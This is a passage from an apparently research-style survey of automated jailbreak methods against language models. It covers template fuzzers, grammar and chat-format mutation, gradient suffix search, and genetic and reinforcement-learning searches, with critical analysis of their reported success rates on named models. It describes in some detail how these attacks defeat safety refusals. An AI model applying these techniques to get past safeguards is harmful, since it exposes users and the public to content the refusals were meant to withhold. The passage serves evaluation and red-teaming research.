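The human-written templates also lack variety. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) describes a collection of 79 templates from a shared online repository, several of them close variants of one well-known prompt. After the researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable templates and set ten aside, 33 of the remaining 64 relied on role-play, so a fuzzer that starts from this set will mostly produce more role-play.

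Starting from better seed templates helps GPTFuzzer. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), researchers ran it on Llama-2-7B twice, once from its original 77 templates and once from 48 templates derived from its own earlier successful attacks. The smaller set gave better results with fewer queries. GPTFuzzer can therefore improve its own seeds, although the new templates probably carry over many of the original ideas.

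### Results from other groups

Later researchers have used GPTFuzzer as a baseline for their own tools. They had a reason to want their tools to outperform it, and they usually gave it far fewer queries than Yu and colleagues did.

In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services on 200 questions with 4,000 queries, or 20 per question. They gave it the same rewriting model and judge as their own tool, along with several engineering improvements. It still jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on every question, but succeeded on only 58% with GPT-4 Turbo and 28% with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. With five times as many queries, the GPT-4o figure rose to 69%.

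Much of the gap comes from how GPTFuzzer uses its queries. It tries every new template on every question still being tested, so 4,000 queries cover only about two dozen templates on a difficult model. Goel and colleagues criticised this as wasteful and had their own tool abandon a template after a run of early failures. When they removed that rule, their tool's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%, close to GPTFuzzer's. They also found that GPTFuzzer's templates often worked on the same questions and left the hard ones unanswered. This is a natural result of rewarding a template for its total number of successes, since the tenth template that works on the easy questions gets as much reward as the first.

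GPTFuzzer's single-question search also does worse with fewer queries. Shen and colleagues tested it on 50 questions with Llama-2-7B, and it succeeded on 8 with 50 queries per question and on 15 with 100. The preprint's higher result, 43 out of 46, came with a limit of 500 queries per question and an average of 178. In a broader test with 100 new templates and 520 questions, GPTFuzzer averaged 41.7% top-1 and 72.1% top-5 over twelve open models.

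The most recent figures, in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), cover six models:

| Target model | GPTFuzzer's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 79% |
| Vicuna | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% |

Newer models can be easier to jailbreak this way. Llama 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, which was the difficult model to jailbreak in 2023. But GPTFuzzer almost completely failed on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model and the newest of the six. Asking that model the prohibited questions directly, without a template, worked about 3% of the time.

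## Fuzzers that mutate grammar, questions and chat formats

GPTFuzzer depends on handwritten templates, wastes queries, and writes new templates without taking into account the question that will be inserted. Other fuzzers try to avoid one or more of these weaknesses. TurboFuzzLLM still mutates templates but wastes fewer queries. JADE and LingFuzz reword the question, PAPILLON writes a story around it, and TemplateFuzz changes the chat formatting that marks who is speaking.

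| Tool | What it alters | Starting material | Weakness it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurboFuzzLLM (2025) | Templates | Handwritten templates | Wasted queries and repeated success on easy questions |
| JADE (2023) | Grammar of the question | Plain questions | Unnatural text that developers can learn to block |
| LingFuzz (2026) | Words and grammar of the question | Plain questions | Tests that resemble each other and go stale |
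| PAPILLON (2024) | The scenario around the question | None | Dependence on handwritten templates, and long prompts |
| TemplateFuzz (2026) | The chat format | The model's default format | The effort of writing long prompts |

### Searching templates more economically

Dongyu Yao and three colleagues presented another early fuzzer, FuzzLLM, at a signal-processing conference in 2024. It builds prompts by combining template components. Gong and colleagues group it with GPTFuzzer because both need handwritten material and their success depends heavily on how good and varied that material is.

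TurboFuzzLLM comes from five researchers at Amazon Web Services in the United States, so it is not Chinese research under any of the affiliation rules. Goel and colleagues kept GPTFuzzer's loop and added five mutation operators. Two insert fixed text, and the other three use a language model to rewrite templates. Two of those three give the model examples of templates that have already worked, so it can imitate several rounds of successful changes in one step.

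They also replaced random operator selection with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how useful each action is in each situation. Here the situation $s$ is the handwritten template from which the current one descends, and the action $m$ is an operator. After each round, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,m) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,m) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s,a)\right)$$

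The reward $r$ is the new template's success rate. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the best estimate for that family of templates. Goel and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\gamma$ to 0.1. Suppose an operator's estimate is 0.10, the best estimate in the family is 0.20, and the new template works on 30% of the questions. The new estimate is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times (0.30 + 0.02)$, or about 0.19. The program picks entirely at random at first, and the share of random picks then falls step by step to 20%.

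To save queries, TurboFuzzLLM adds a warm-up stage that tries the handwritten templates before any mutation. Its rule for abandoning bad templates, called early exit, applies after 20 failures in a row from a set of 200 questions. With 4,000 queries, the tool succeeded on all 200 questions on five models from 2023 and 2024. Its ablation on GPT-4o gave these results:

| Version | Questions answered |
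| --- | --- |
| Complete tool | 98% |
| Without the warm-up | 93% |
| Without the new selection methods | 76% |
| Without the new operators | 54% |
| Without the warm-up or early exit | 42% |
| Without early exit | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |

Removing both query-saving features did less harm than removing early exit alone, probably because of the warm-up. Without early exit, the warm-up tries every handwritten template on every unanswered question. At least 138 of the 200 questions were still unanswered at the end of that run, so 4,000 queries could cover at most 28 templates. If the tool started from GPTFuzzer's 77 templates, the run ended before any fuzzing began. The difference between 42% and 93%, both without the warm-up, is a fairer measure of early exit and is still the largest effect in the table.

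Goel and colleagues then paired 1,171 of the successful prompts with safe responses and trained Google's Gemma 7B on the pairs to help it resist jailbreaks. A new run of the fuzzer succeeded on 26% of the questions, down from 100%. The old templates' combined success rate on 100 questions from a separate benchmark also fell, from 100% to 35%. But 971 of the training prompts combined those same templates with those same questions, so the second test partly measures memorisation. Neither test included harmless questions, so a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would have scored even better.

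### Changing the grammar of the question

JADE rewrites the question itself as a more complicated sentence instead of using a template. Zhang and colleagues objected that templates surround a question with irrelevant text, which developers can learn to recognise and block.

The method comes from Chomsky's 1950s theory of transformational-generative grammar. Its generative rules describe how a sentence divides into phrases, and those phrases into smaller parts, forming a tree. Its transformational rules relate sentences that share an underlying meaning. Zhang and colleagues illustrate them with "A rise in the price of oil was announced". Moving one phrase gives "A rise was announced in the price of oil", and replacing one word gives "A rise in the price of oil was declared".

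JADE runs a standard parser on a prohibited question to get its syntax tree. It then applies rules, written by native speakers of Chinese and English, that add phrases, move them, or swap in synonyms. The tree gets deeper and related words move further apart, which linguists treat as signs of complexity. The program sends increasingly complex versions to a model until one gets an unsafe answer. In a small test with eight Chinese questions on one open model, most needed fewer than seven mutations.

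Zhang and colleagues say that the rewriting largely preserves meaning. This is more plausible for the rules that move phrases than for those that add them. For example, "How does the elderly butler leave without waking anyone?" asks for something more specific than "How does the butler leave?" Zhang and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with a language model and found that JADE's questions stayed closer to the originals than template prompts did. Template prompts are easy to beat on this measure, since a template can add several paragraphs to a one-line question.

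They tested 18 models in 2023, the commercial ones between 1 and 10 September:

| Group | Models | Original questions | Average unsafe rate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Chinese | 8 | 200 | 74.1% | 49.0% | 93.5% |
| Commercial Chinese | 6 | 50 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 90.0% |
| Commercial English-language | 4 | 80 | 74.4% | 35.0% | 91.3% |

The paper gives the unsafe rate for the original questions as about 20% in one place and 10% in another. Either way, the increase to over 70% overstates the effect of grammar, because Zhang and colleagues ran JADE on one model in each group and tested the group's other models only with the rewritten questions that had worked on the first.

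Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving an unsafe answer to any prohibited question, however it is worded. If a program tries five versions of each question, at least one version will succeed for 67% of questions ($1-0.8^5$), even though the rewriting had no effect. The results on the other models are better evidence, because nobody chose the questions for working on those models. Still, some questions probably survived the selection because they were easier to get answered however they were worded. A fair test would rewrite every question the same number of times and count every attempt.

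It's also unclear why complicated grammar would defeat a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that humans are born with a universal grammar and that models, which lack it, can't recognise the same bad intention in endless different structures. Gong and colleagues summarise a simpler explanation from earlier research, called mismatched generalisation, in which a model's general abilities cover more kinds of text than its safety training does. If so, any unusual wording might work, however simple its grammar. Comparing JADE's questions with the originals can't show which explanation is right, because JADE's versions are both more complex and less familiar.

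All the models JADE tested in 2023 now have successors. LingFuzz, a tool presented at the FSE software-engineering conference in July 2026, applies a similar idea to newer concerns. It changes a question's words and syntax while keeping the intention, then mutates the results again, so testers can keep generating new questions as models change. On three GPT-series models, it succeeded in 81.3% of cases from JailbreakBench, a public set of prohibited requests.

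LingFuzz's developers report that this was about as effective as earlier tools, but that its questions were more than three times as diverse, based on how many word sequences the questions shared. They also found the tool five times less sensitive to changes between model versions. For a model developer who wants to retest every release, this lower sensitivity may matter more than a higher success rate on one version.

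### Writing a scenario for each question

PAPILLON still uses templates but starts with an empty template pool. GPT-3.5 Turbo is given each question and writes a template that assigns the target model a role or sets the question in a fictional scene, so it can fit the story to the question. GPTFuzzer's operators rewrite templates without the question, and Gong and colleagues argue that this makes many of the results redundant or useless.

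The program works in two phases. In the first, each question gets up to 10 attempts. If a template works, it goes into the pool and the program moves on to the next question. In the second phase, each remaining question gets up to 90 more attempts. The program can now use GPTFuzzer's tree search to pick templates from the pool, so templates that worked on easy questions become starting points for harder ones. A third operator takes a template that has already worked and adds a few introductory sentences for the new question.

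This reuse made little difference on weak models but a large one on GPT-4. With the role-play operator alone, PAPILLON succeeded on 34% of the questions on GPT-4. Adding the fictional scenes raised this to 46%, and adding the third operator raised it to 80%. Only the third operator is designed to build on an earlier success, so the fuzzing loop seems to account for much of the result on GPT-4, not just the request to a language model for a good story.

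PAPILLON starts with an empty pool, but it still relies on human ideas. Gong and colleagues wrote role-play and fictional settings, which people had found by hand long before, into the operators' instructions. They acknowledge this reliance on human knowledge but call it minimal. I think that understates it, since the instructions determine what kind of template PAPILLON can write. The tool does remove the work of collecting templates and replacing them when they stop working.

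Gong and colleagues compared PAPILLON with five other attacks on seven models, with a limit of 100 queries per question. The other attacks were GPTFuzzer; GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix; AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm; and PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to revise the prompts. GCG and AutoDAN need white-box access, so they have no results on the three commercial models.

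| Target model | PAPILLON | GPTFuzzer | Best of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 90% | 72% (PAIR) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 38% | 52% (TAP) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 40% | 58% (GCG) |
| Guanaco-7B | 98% | 18% | 48% (TAP) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% | 52% (PAIR) |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 22% | 12% (PAIR) |
| Gemini-Pro | 82% | 10% | 12% (PAIR) |

According to the abstract, PAPILLON beats existing attacks by more than 60 points on the three commercial models. But in the full results, its lead over the best baseline is 2 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58 on GPT-4 and 70 on Gemini-Pro. The abstract also gives a success rate of 74% for Gemini-Pro, and the discussion of smaller rewriting models gives 100% for what appears to be the default set-up.

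The results also vary considerably by chance. Every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 questions. When Gong and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 150 queries per question, success on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% to 68%. Extra attempts shouldn't make an attack weaker, so even differences of ten points or more may mean very little. Chance could explain PAPILLON's lead over GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its leads on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are far too large for that.

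Commercial services charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so shorter prompts are cheaper. Gong and colleagues limited prompt length while the model was writing, because shortening finished prompts often made them fail.

| Token limit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 60% | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 78% | 68% | 40% |
| 150 | 82% | 66% | 74% | 44% |
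| 200 (default) | 90% | 80% | 82% | 58% |
| 250 | 94% | 72% | 76% | 60% |
| 300 | 88% | 76% | 52% | 50% |

The abstract highlights GPT-4's 78% success rate at 100 tokens, which is close to its rate at twice that length. But GPT-4's rate drops to 66% at 150 tokens, and the 100-token limit lowered success on the other three models by 14 to 20 points. The limit also covers only the role-play and scene-setting operators. The third operator has its own allowance of 100 tokens, so some prompts in the 100-token test were probably longer than 100 tokens.

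PAPILLON doesn't need an especially capable model to write its templates. With Vicuna-7B in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo, success stayed at 80% on GPT-4 and 76% on Gemini-Pro. The newest target, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from late 2024, answered 64% of the questions, while the older Llama-2-70B answered all of them. Gong and colleagues also found that several common filters often failed to stop the attack.

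### Changing the chat format

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous piece of text. To prepare that text, software adds the developer's standing instructions, labels each message with its speaker, inserts separators and ends with a cue for the model to respond. Shen and colleagues call this arrangement a chat template. Unlike the templates that GPTFuzzer mutates, a chat template holds the entire conversation, and every chat model comes with one.

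TemplateFuzz uses the model's default format as its first seed, so it needs no collection of jailbreaks. In each round, it picks a format from the pool, chooses which elements to change, and usually has DeepSeek-Chat write the replacements. People still supply some of the ideas, as with PAPILLON, because Shen and colleagues wrote three examples for each rule by hand. They justify this approach by arguing that ordinary jailbreaks require long, carefully written prompts. In one example, the written prompt took about 200 tokens and the altered format about 25.

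The search keeps GPTFuzzer's tree but limits its growth. A new format enters the tree only if its success rate is above average and it barely reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The program later removes formats that stop producing improvements. It selects mutation rules at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$\text{score} = c_1 J + (1-c_1)A + c_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

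where $J$ is the rule's average success rate, $A$ is the model's accuracy under that rule, $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is how often the program has used the rule. Shen and colleagues set $c_1$ to 0.2 and reduced $c_2$ from 2 to 1 during the run.

With these settings, past success has little influence on the choice of rule. Suppose that after 100 rounds the program has used two rules 20 times each, with an accuracy of 0.5 under both, and that one has a success rate of 0.6 and the other 0.3. With $c_2$ at 1, their scores are 1.00 and 0.94, so the program picks the rule that works twice as often only about 6% more often. In the ablation on Llama-2-7B, replacing the guided search with random choices lowered top-1 ASR from 96% to 74%. Most of that difference probably came from choosing better formats to mutate rather than better rules.

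Combining the rules also helped. On that model, each of the five rules reached between 27% and 60% when used alone, while all five together reached 96%.

In the main test, each fuzzer produced 100 templates or formats and tried every one on 520 prohibited questions. Shen and colleagues also included ChatBug, the earlier attack that removes or replaces the whole format. The averages over twelve open models, with those of the other attacks calculated from TemplateFuzz's reported leads, were:

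| Attack | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TemplateFuzz | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 69.2% | 89.1% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 68.4% | 83.9% |
| ChatBug | 42.6% | 51.2% (all six variants) |

The 98.2% in the abstract is the top-5 figure. GPTFuzzer's averages are much higher than its results on Llama-2-7B alone, which were 41.7% and 72.1%. TurboFuzzLLM did slightly worse than GPTFuzzer here, although it had easily beaten it in Amazon's tests. This may be because giving every tool 100 templates and trying each on every question removes the benefit of abandoning bad templates early.

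TemplateFuzz also did little damage to the models' ordinary abilities. It lowered average accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects by 1.1%, while ChatBug lowered it by more than 9.5%. One ChatBug variant lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 30%.

The comparison with GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM is less fair than it looks in the table. Those tools can change only what a user types, while in the open-model tests TemplateFuzz can change everything around the user's message, including the developer's instructions. Anyone with that much access already runs the deployment and could instead retrain the model to stop refusing. The 98.2% figure is therefore very weak evidence about whether a customer could jailbreak a company's chatbot built on one of these models.

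The twelve models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, all refused most prohibited questions in their default format. On 11 of them, asking directly worked less than 3% of the time. If changing the format removes most of those refusals without affecting accuracy, then the refusals learned in safety training depend on the format much more than the models' knowledge does. A company that installs an open model with its own format could weaken the refusals by accident. Any service that lets customers supply part of the format is also at risk, and Shen and colleagues give a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud as an example.

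Their test on five commercial models is closer to what an ordinary attacker can do. They could not edit these models' formats, so they ran the fuzzer on formats from related open models and put the results into ordinary prompts. They used 100 questions and 50 rounds per model.

| Commercial model | Best single format (top-1) | Best five formats (top-5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 100% | 100% |
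| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 51% | 81% |
| Qwen-Plus | 40% | 100% |

The top-5 figure averages 90%, but the single best format averages only 63%. On Qwen-Plus, no format worked on more than 40 questions, yet five together covered all 100, so they must have worked on largely different questions. Shen and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. It has no results for other attacks or for asking the questions directly, so it is hard to tell how much the altered formats contributed. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so the results don't show how the method would do on the leading models of 2026.

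Shen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to affected developers, including Meta and Alibaba Cloud, and waited three months before publishing. They suggest training models on many formats, so that refusals don't depend on any one of them, but they haven't tested whether this works.

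## Genetic search and gradient search

GPTFuzzer doesn't distinguish prompts that nearly worked from those that came nowhere close. Other attacks give every attempt a numerical score, so they can build on the prompts that nearly worked. Useful scores are hard to get, and the most informative ones require access that ordinary customers don't have.

### GCG: following the gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They worked in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. GCG leaves the question unchanged and adds a suffix, which it improves one token at a time.

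The score measures how likely the model is to start its response by agreeing. For the bookshop chatbot, the target opening could be "Sure, the murderer is". Anyone with the model's weights can compute the probability of that opening, even if the model would never write it. If $x$ is the input, including the suffix, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

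A lower loss means a more likely opening. Suppose the opening has four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0036, which gives a loss of 5.63. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.02, the loss falls to 4.93. The model will almost certainly still refuse, so a fuzzer would record the same failure for both suffixes, but the lower loss shows that the new suffix made the opening more likely.

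Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a response because a question has many acceptable answers, and a complete target answer would fit only one question. They also made the opening repeat the question, because a suffix optimized for "Sure" alone could lead the model to say "Sure" and then change the subject. The loss doesn't measure whether the rest of the response is useful, so the method relies on the model's tendency to continue as it began.

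The search then has to find better suffixes. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token, too many to test at every step. The gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist:

1. For each position in the suffix, shortlist the tokens whose gradients predict the largest drop in loss.
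2. Pick a batch of these swaps at random, across all positions.
3. Run the model on each and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, then repeat.

An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position first and tests swaps only there. The difference is small, but GCG made the model output an exact string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. GCG also got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100 prohibited behaviours. To find one suffix for many questions, GCG adds up the losses across questions, starting with one question and including another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. It can also add up losses across several models, and some of the resulting suffixes worked on models that the search hadn't used.

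GCG needs white-box access to compute gradients. Its suffixes look like gibberish because the loss doesn't measure grammar or meaning. GCG keeps a token if it lowers the loss, even if the token is half a word next to a stray bracket.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so ordinary prose has low perplexity. In one comparison, a handwritten template had a perplexity of 23, while GCG's prompts averaged between 459 and 1,532, depending on the target model. A filter that rejects high-perplexity inputs therefore stops many GCG attacks.

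### AutoDAN: breeding readable prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues made that comparison in *AutoDAN* (2023). They wanted an automatic attack that produced readable text. They worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Davis. None of them was at a Chinese institution, so AutoDAN does not count as Chinese research under the one-author rule, although Chinese groups often use it as a baseline.

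AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate prompts and gives each a fitness score. It selects fitter candidates more often as parents. It then combines parts of two parents (crossover) and changes some of the results (mutation). The offspring form most of the next generation.

AutoDAN's fitness score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so the two attacks optimize the same objective with different search methods. AutoDAN doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probabilities the model assigns to the target opening. Papers classify AutoDAN differently. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) calls it grey-box, while *REPRO* (2026) lists it as white-box. Gong and colleagues call it grey-box in their text and black-box in their comparison table. The black-box label is wrong because the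 score can't be computed from the chatbot's text alone.

AutoDAN has a language model rewrite one handwritten template to produce the first population of prompts. At the lower level of its search, it gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages this with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms. At the higher level, it swaps whole sentences between prompts and has a language model reword some of the results.

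Here is one generation with four harmless texts and invented fitness values. The best possible fitness is zero.

| Text | Fitness at first | Fitness after word changes | Chance of selection per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The shop is quiet. Rain is falling. | −2.0 | −2.0 | Kept unchanged |
| 2. The store is warm. A bell rings. | −3.5 | −3.0 | 67% |
| 3. The shop is dark. A cat sleeps. | −4.0 | −4.0 | 24% |
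| 4. The store is busy. Music plays. | −5.5 | −5.0 | 9% |

"Shop" appears in texts 1 and 3, so it scores −3.0. "Store" appears in texts 2 and 4 and scores −4.5. The program therefore changes "store" to "shop" in texts 2 and 4 and scores them again. (The word may not deserve the credit. Text 1 might have done well because of the rain.)

The best text, text 1, goes straight into the next generation. For the other three places, the program draws parents with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{fitness}}$, so one extra point of fitness makes a text about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Suppose it draws text 2 twice and text 3 once. Swapping the second sentences of texts 2 and 3 gives "The shop is warm. A cat sleeps." and "The shop is dark. A bell rings." A language model rewords the other copy of text 2 as "The shop feels warm. A bell is ringing." These three texts join text 1 in the next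 generation, even if none of the four original texts worked as a jailbreak.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench, a set of 520 prohibited requests that Zou and colleagues had published. A language model judged whether each response really answered the request:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten template | 33.9% | 35.4% | 3.5% |
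| GCG | 87.5% | 97.5% | 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, sentence level only | 95.0% | 94.6% | 58.5% |
| AutoDAN, both levels | 91.7% | 93.7% | 65.6% |

The word level helped only on Llama 2, and even there it contributed less than the other parts of the design. A basic genetic algorithm succeeded on 28% of the requests. Starting from the handwritten template raised this to 42%, using a language model for the rewording raised it to 58%, and adding the word level raised it to 66%. Much of AutoDAN's strength therefore comes from a good starting text and a good rewriter, which template fuzzers also have.

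These results are for Llama 2 without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Liu and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt, and they compare the problem to a vanishing gradient. If all candidates score almost equally badly, the algorithm has little basis for choosing among them.

### Staying close to the question

*Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses no template. Its population consists of paraphrases of the question, and the goal is to find one that gets an answer while staying as close as possible to the original meaning. The program drops any paraphrase that fails to get an answer and selects among the rest using a numerical similarity score from a separate language model. Li and colleagues describe this as optimising two objectives, although success is only a yes-or-no filter.

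The program starts with 550 versions of the question, made by replacing words with synonyms. It then paraphrases these using set sentence structures to make about 1,100 candidates. In each later generation, it chooses up to 12 successful paraphrases, favouring those with higher similarity, and rewrites each in ten sentence structures. Li and colleagues call this step crossover, although each new prompt has only one parent. A run lasts at most ten generations and stops early if similarity doesn't improve for three.

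They tested the method on the 100 questions from GPTFuzzer and counted a success only if similarity was at least 70%:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 1.4% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| AutoDAN, sentence level only (any similarity) | 30.6% | 79.8% | 94.2% |
| First population, no evolution | 58.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Complete method | 66.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

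In the third row, the paraphrases beat AutoDAN on all three models before any evolution. Without the similarity requirement, they already succeeded on every question on each model, so evolution could only improve similarity. On Llama 2, evolution raised the average from 71% to 73%.

This isn't surprising with 1,100 attempts per question. As with JADE, counting a question as answered if any version works inflates the success rate, and here there are far more versions. The judge also counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so a confused or irrelevant response could pass, and more attempts gave more chances for that to happen.

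### Learning which mutation to use

Chen and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, built RLbreaker, which keeps GPTFuzzer's five mutation operators but uses a small neural network to choose between them. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. It takes a numerical summary of the current prompt and picks an operator, which a language model then applies. Each training attempt allows up to five of these steps.

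RLbreaker's reward measures how close the target model's response is in meaning to an answer to the same question from a model without safety training. This gives RLbreaker a graded score from text alone, without the probabilities that AutoDAN needs. It needs reference answers for the training questions but not for new ones.

Chen and colleagues used 40% of AdvBench for training and 60% for testing, with a limit of 10,000 queries to the target model for each attack. For RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer, this limit included training. GPT-4 judged the responses:

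| Attack | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLbreaker | 52.5% | 100% | 36.9% |
| GPTFuzzer | 15.0% | 56.9% | 10.3% |
| AutoDAN | 14.7% | 67.5% | Not tested |
| GCG | 6.6% | 11.9% | Not tested |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest competitor was an attack that disguises the question in a cipher, at 30%.

RLbreaker has an advantage here unrelated to how it chooses operators. During testing, it uses GPT-4 to check each attempt and stops once GPT-4 judges the attack successful, and GPT-4 also determines the reported success rate. The other attacks ran with their default settings, and GPTFuzzer's default judge is its own classifier. RLbreaker could therefore keep trying until GPT-4 judged an attempt successful, and the attempt would count even if that judgment was wrong.

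Chen and colleagues also replaced the trained network with random choices, and success fell noticeably. But the random version had no training phase, while the trained version had used extra queries and could start from prompts it had produced during training. The trained version may therefore have done better because of its starting prompts as well as its choices. GPTFuzzer's ablation is consistent with this, since removing any one of the five operators made little difference.

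Their theoretical argument against random search is weaker. They imagine looking for one square on an $n \times n$ grid. Visiting the squares in order takes at most $n^2$ steps, while random guessing needs about $3n^2$ guesses for a 95% chance of success. But the orderly search is also unguided. It is faster because it never visits the same square twice, so the comparison is little evidence for the value of a learned strategy. A genetic algorithm also isn't purely random, because it selects parents by fitness.

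### Chinese work since 2025

Lee, Ni and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the Shenzhen Key Laboratory for High Performance Data Mining, also criticize the randomness of genetic algorithms in *xJailbreak*. They also use reinforcement learning, but their reward depends on how close a prompt is to harmless and harmful prompts in a model's internal representation of text.

TemplateFuzz is the clearest recent example of score-guided search by a Chinese software-engineering group, but specialists in evolutionary computation have also entered the field. In *Evolving Jailbreaks*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Shenzhen University, the Southern University of Science and Technology, the company Brain-Inspired Technology and NTU Singapore, present EvoJail. This system evolves methods of disguising a question, using DeepSeek-V3 to write the new versions. EvoJail also gives DeepSeek-V3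 information on whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents, so the model can build on changes that helped.

EvoJail aims for both a high success rate and a fluent response. It keeps a range of solutions instead of combining the two objectives into one score. One method beats another outright only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Hong and colleagues measured the results by hypervolume, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a set of solutions covers more of the possible combinations of success and fluency.

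The researchers ran 18 tests on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in 15, and an existing attack based on computer code won the other three, all on GPT-4.1 nano. On new questions, EvoJail led in all four tests on the Llama models but lost both on GPT-4.1 nano. Each EvoJail run creates ten new methods in each of 20 generations and selects the best, while the six competing attacks used their default settings. The 15 wins therefore don't show how much evolution helped beyond letting EvoJail try 200 methods.

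Other recent searches are much smaller. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) describes one that writes prompts in classical Chinese, with a population of five and at most five iterations. Genetic search also remains popular outside China. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), by Anifer, Kembu and colleagues at the University of Pavia and elsewhere, uses it to evolve suffixes without access to the target model's weights or probabilities.

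### Evolution against plain resampling

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is to have a language model rewrite the same starting prompt repeatedly. This baseline is stronger than it sounds, because a 2% chance of success per rewrite gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent rewrites. The added complexity of evolutionary search is justified only if it does better with the same number of queries.

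None of these jailbreak experiments shows that evolving templates beats starting afresh each time. The best evidence comes from GPTFuzzer's ablation, in which choosing templates by past success clearly beat choosing them at random with the same number of queries. But both versions kept successful templates and mutated them further, so the ablation shows only that a good selection rule helps. GPTFuzzer's single-question search, which apparently never went beyond one rewrite of a human-written template, was close to plain resampling and still did well.

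Semantic Mirror Jailbreak comes closest to comparing evolution with fresh paraphrasing at an equal number of queries. Evolution added 7.6 points on Llama 2, but it also used up to about 1,200 queries on top of the original 1,100. Li and colleagues didn't report how many questions the model would have answered if those extra queries had gone to fresh paraphrases instead.

Two ablations have similar problems. In *AgenticRed* (2026), where a language model designs whole attack systems, removing evolutionary selection lowered the best score by 6%. The version without selection produced only one candidate per generation, so it probably tried fewer designs. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) covers attacks on AI agents that search the web. After one round, random evolution did better than a fixed pool of strategies in two of four cases and worse in the other two, and the averages were identical.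 Evolution without useful feedback apparently gained nothing there, but the test didn't compare it with generating fresh prompts.

High success rates don't require a population either. *REPRO* lists reported success rates of 100% for a random search that edits a template and has access to the model's probabilities, and 72% to 98% for AutoDAN. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, so they don't establish which attack is better.

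Researchers who use language models to evolve computer programs have studied the budget problem more carefully. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of runs and the length of each run. The ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with one run ranked best with forty. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues that even comparing strategies at the same number of candidates isn't enough, because some use far more text to produce each one.

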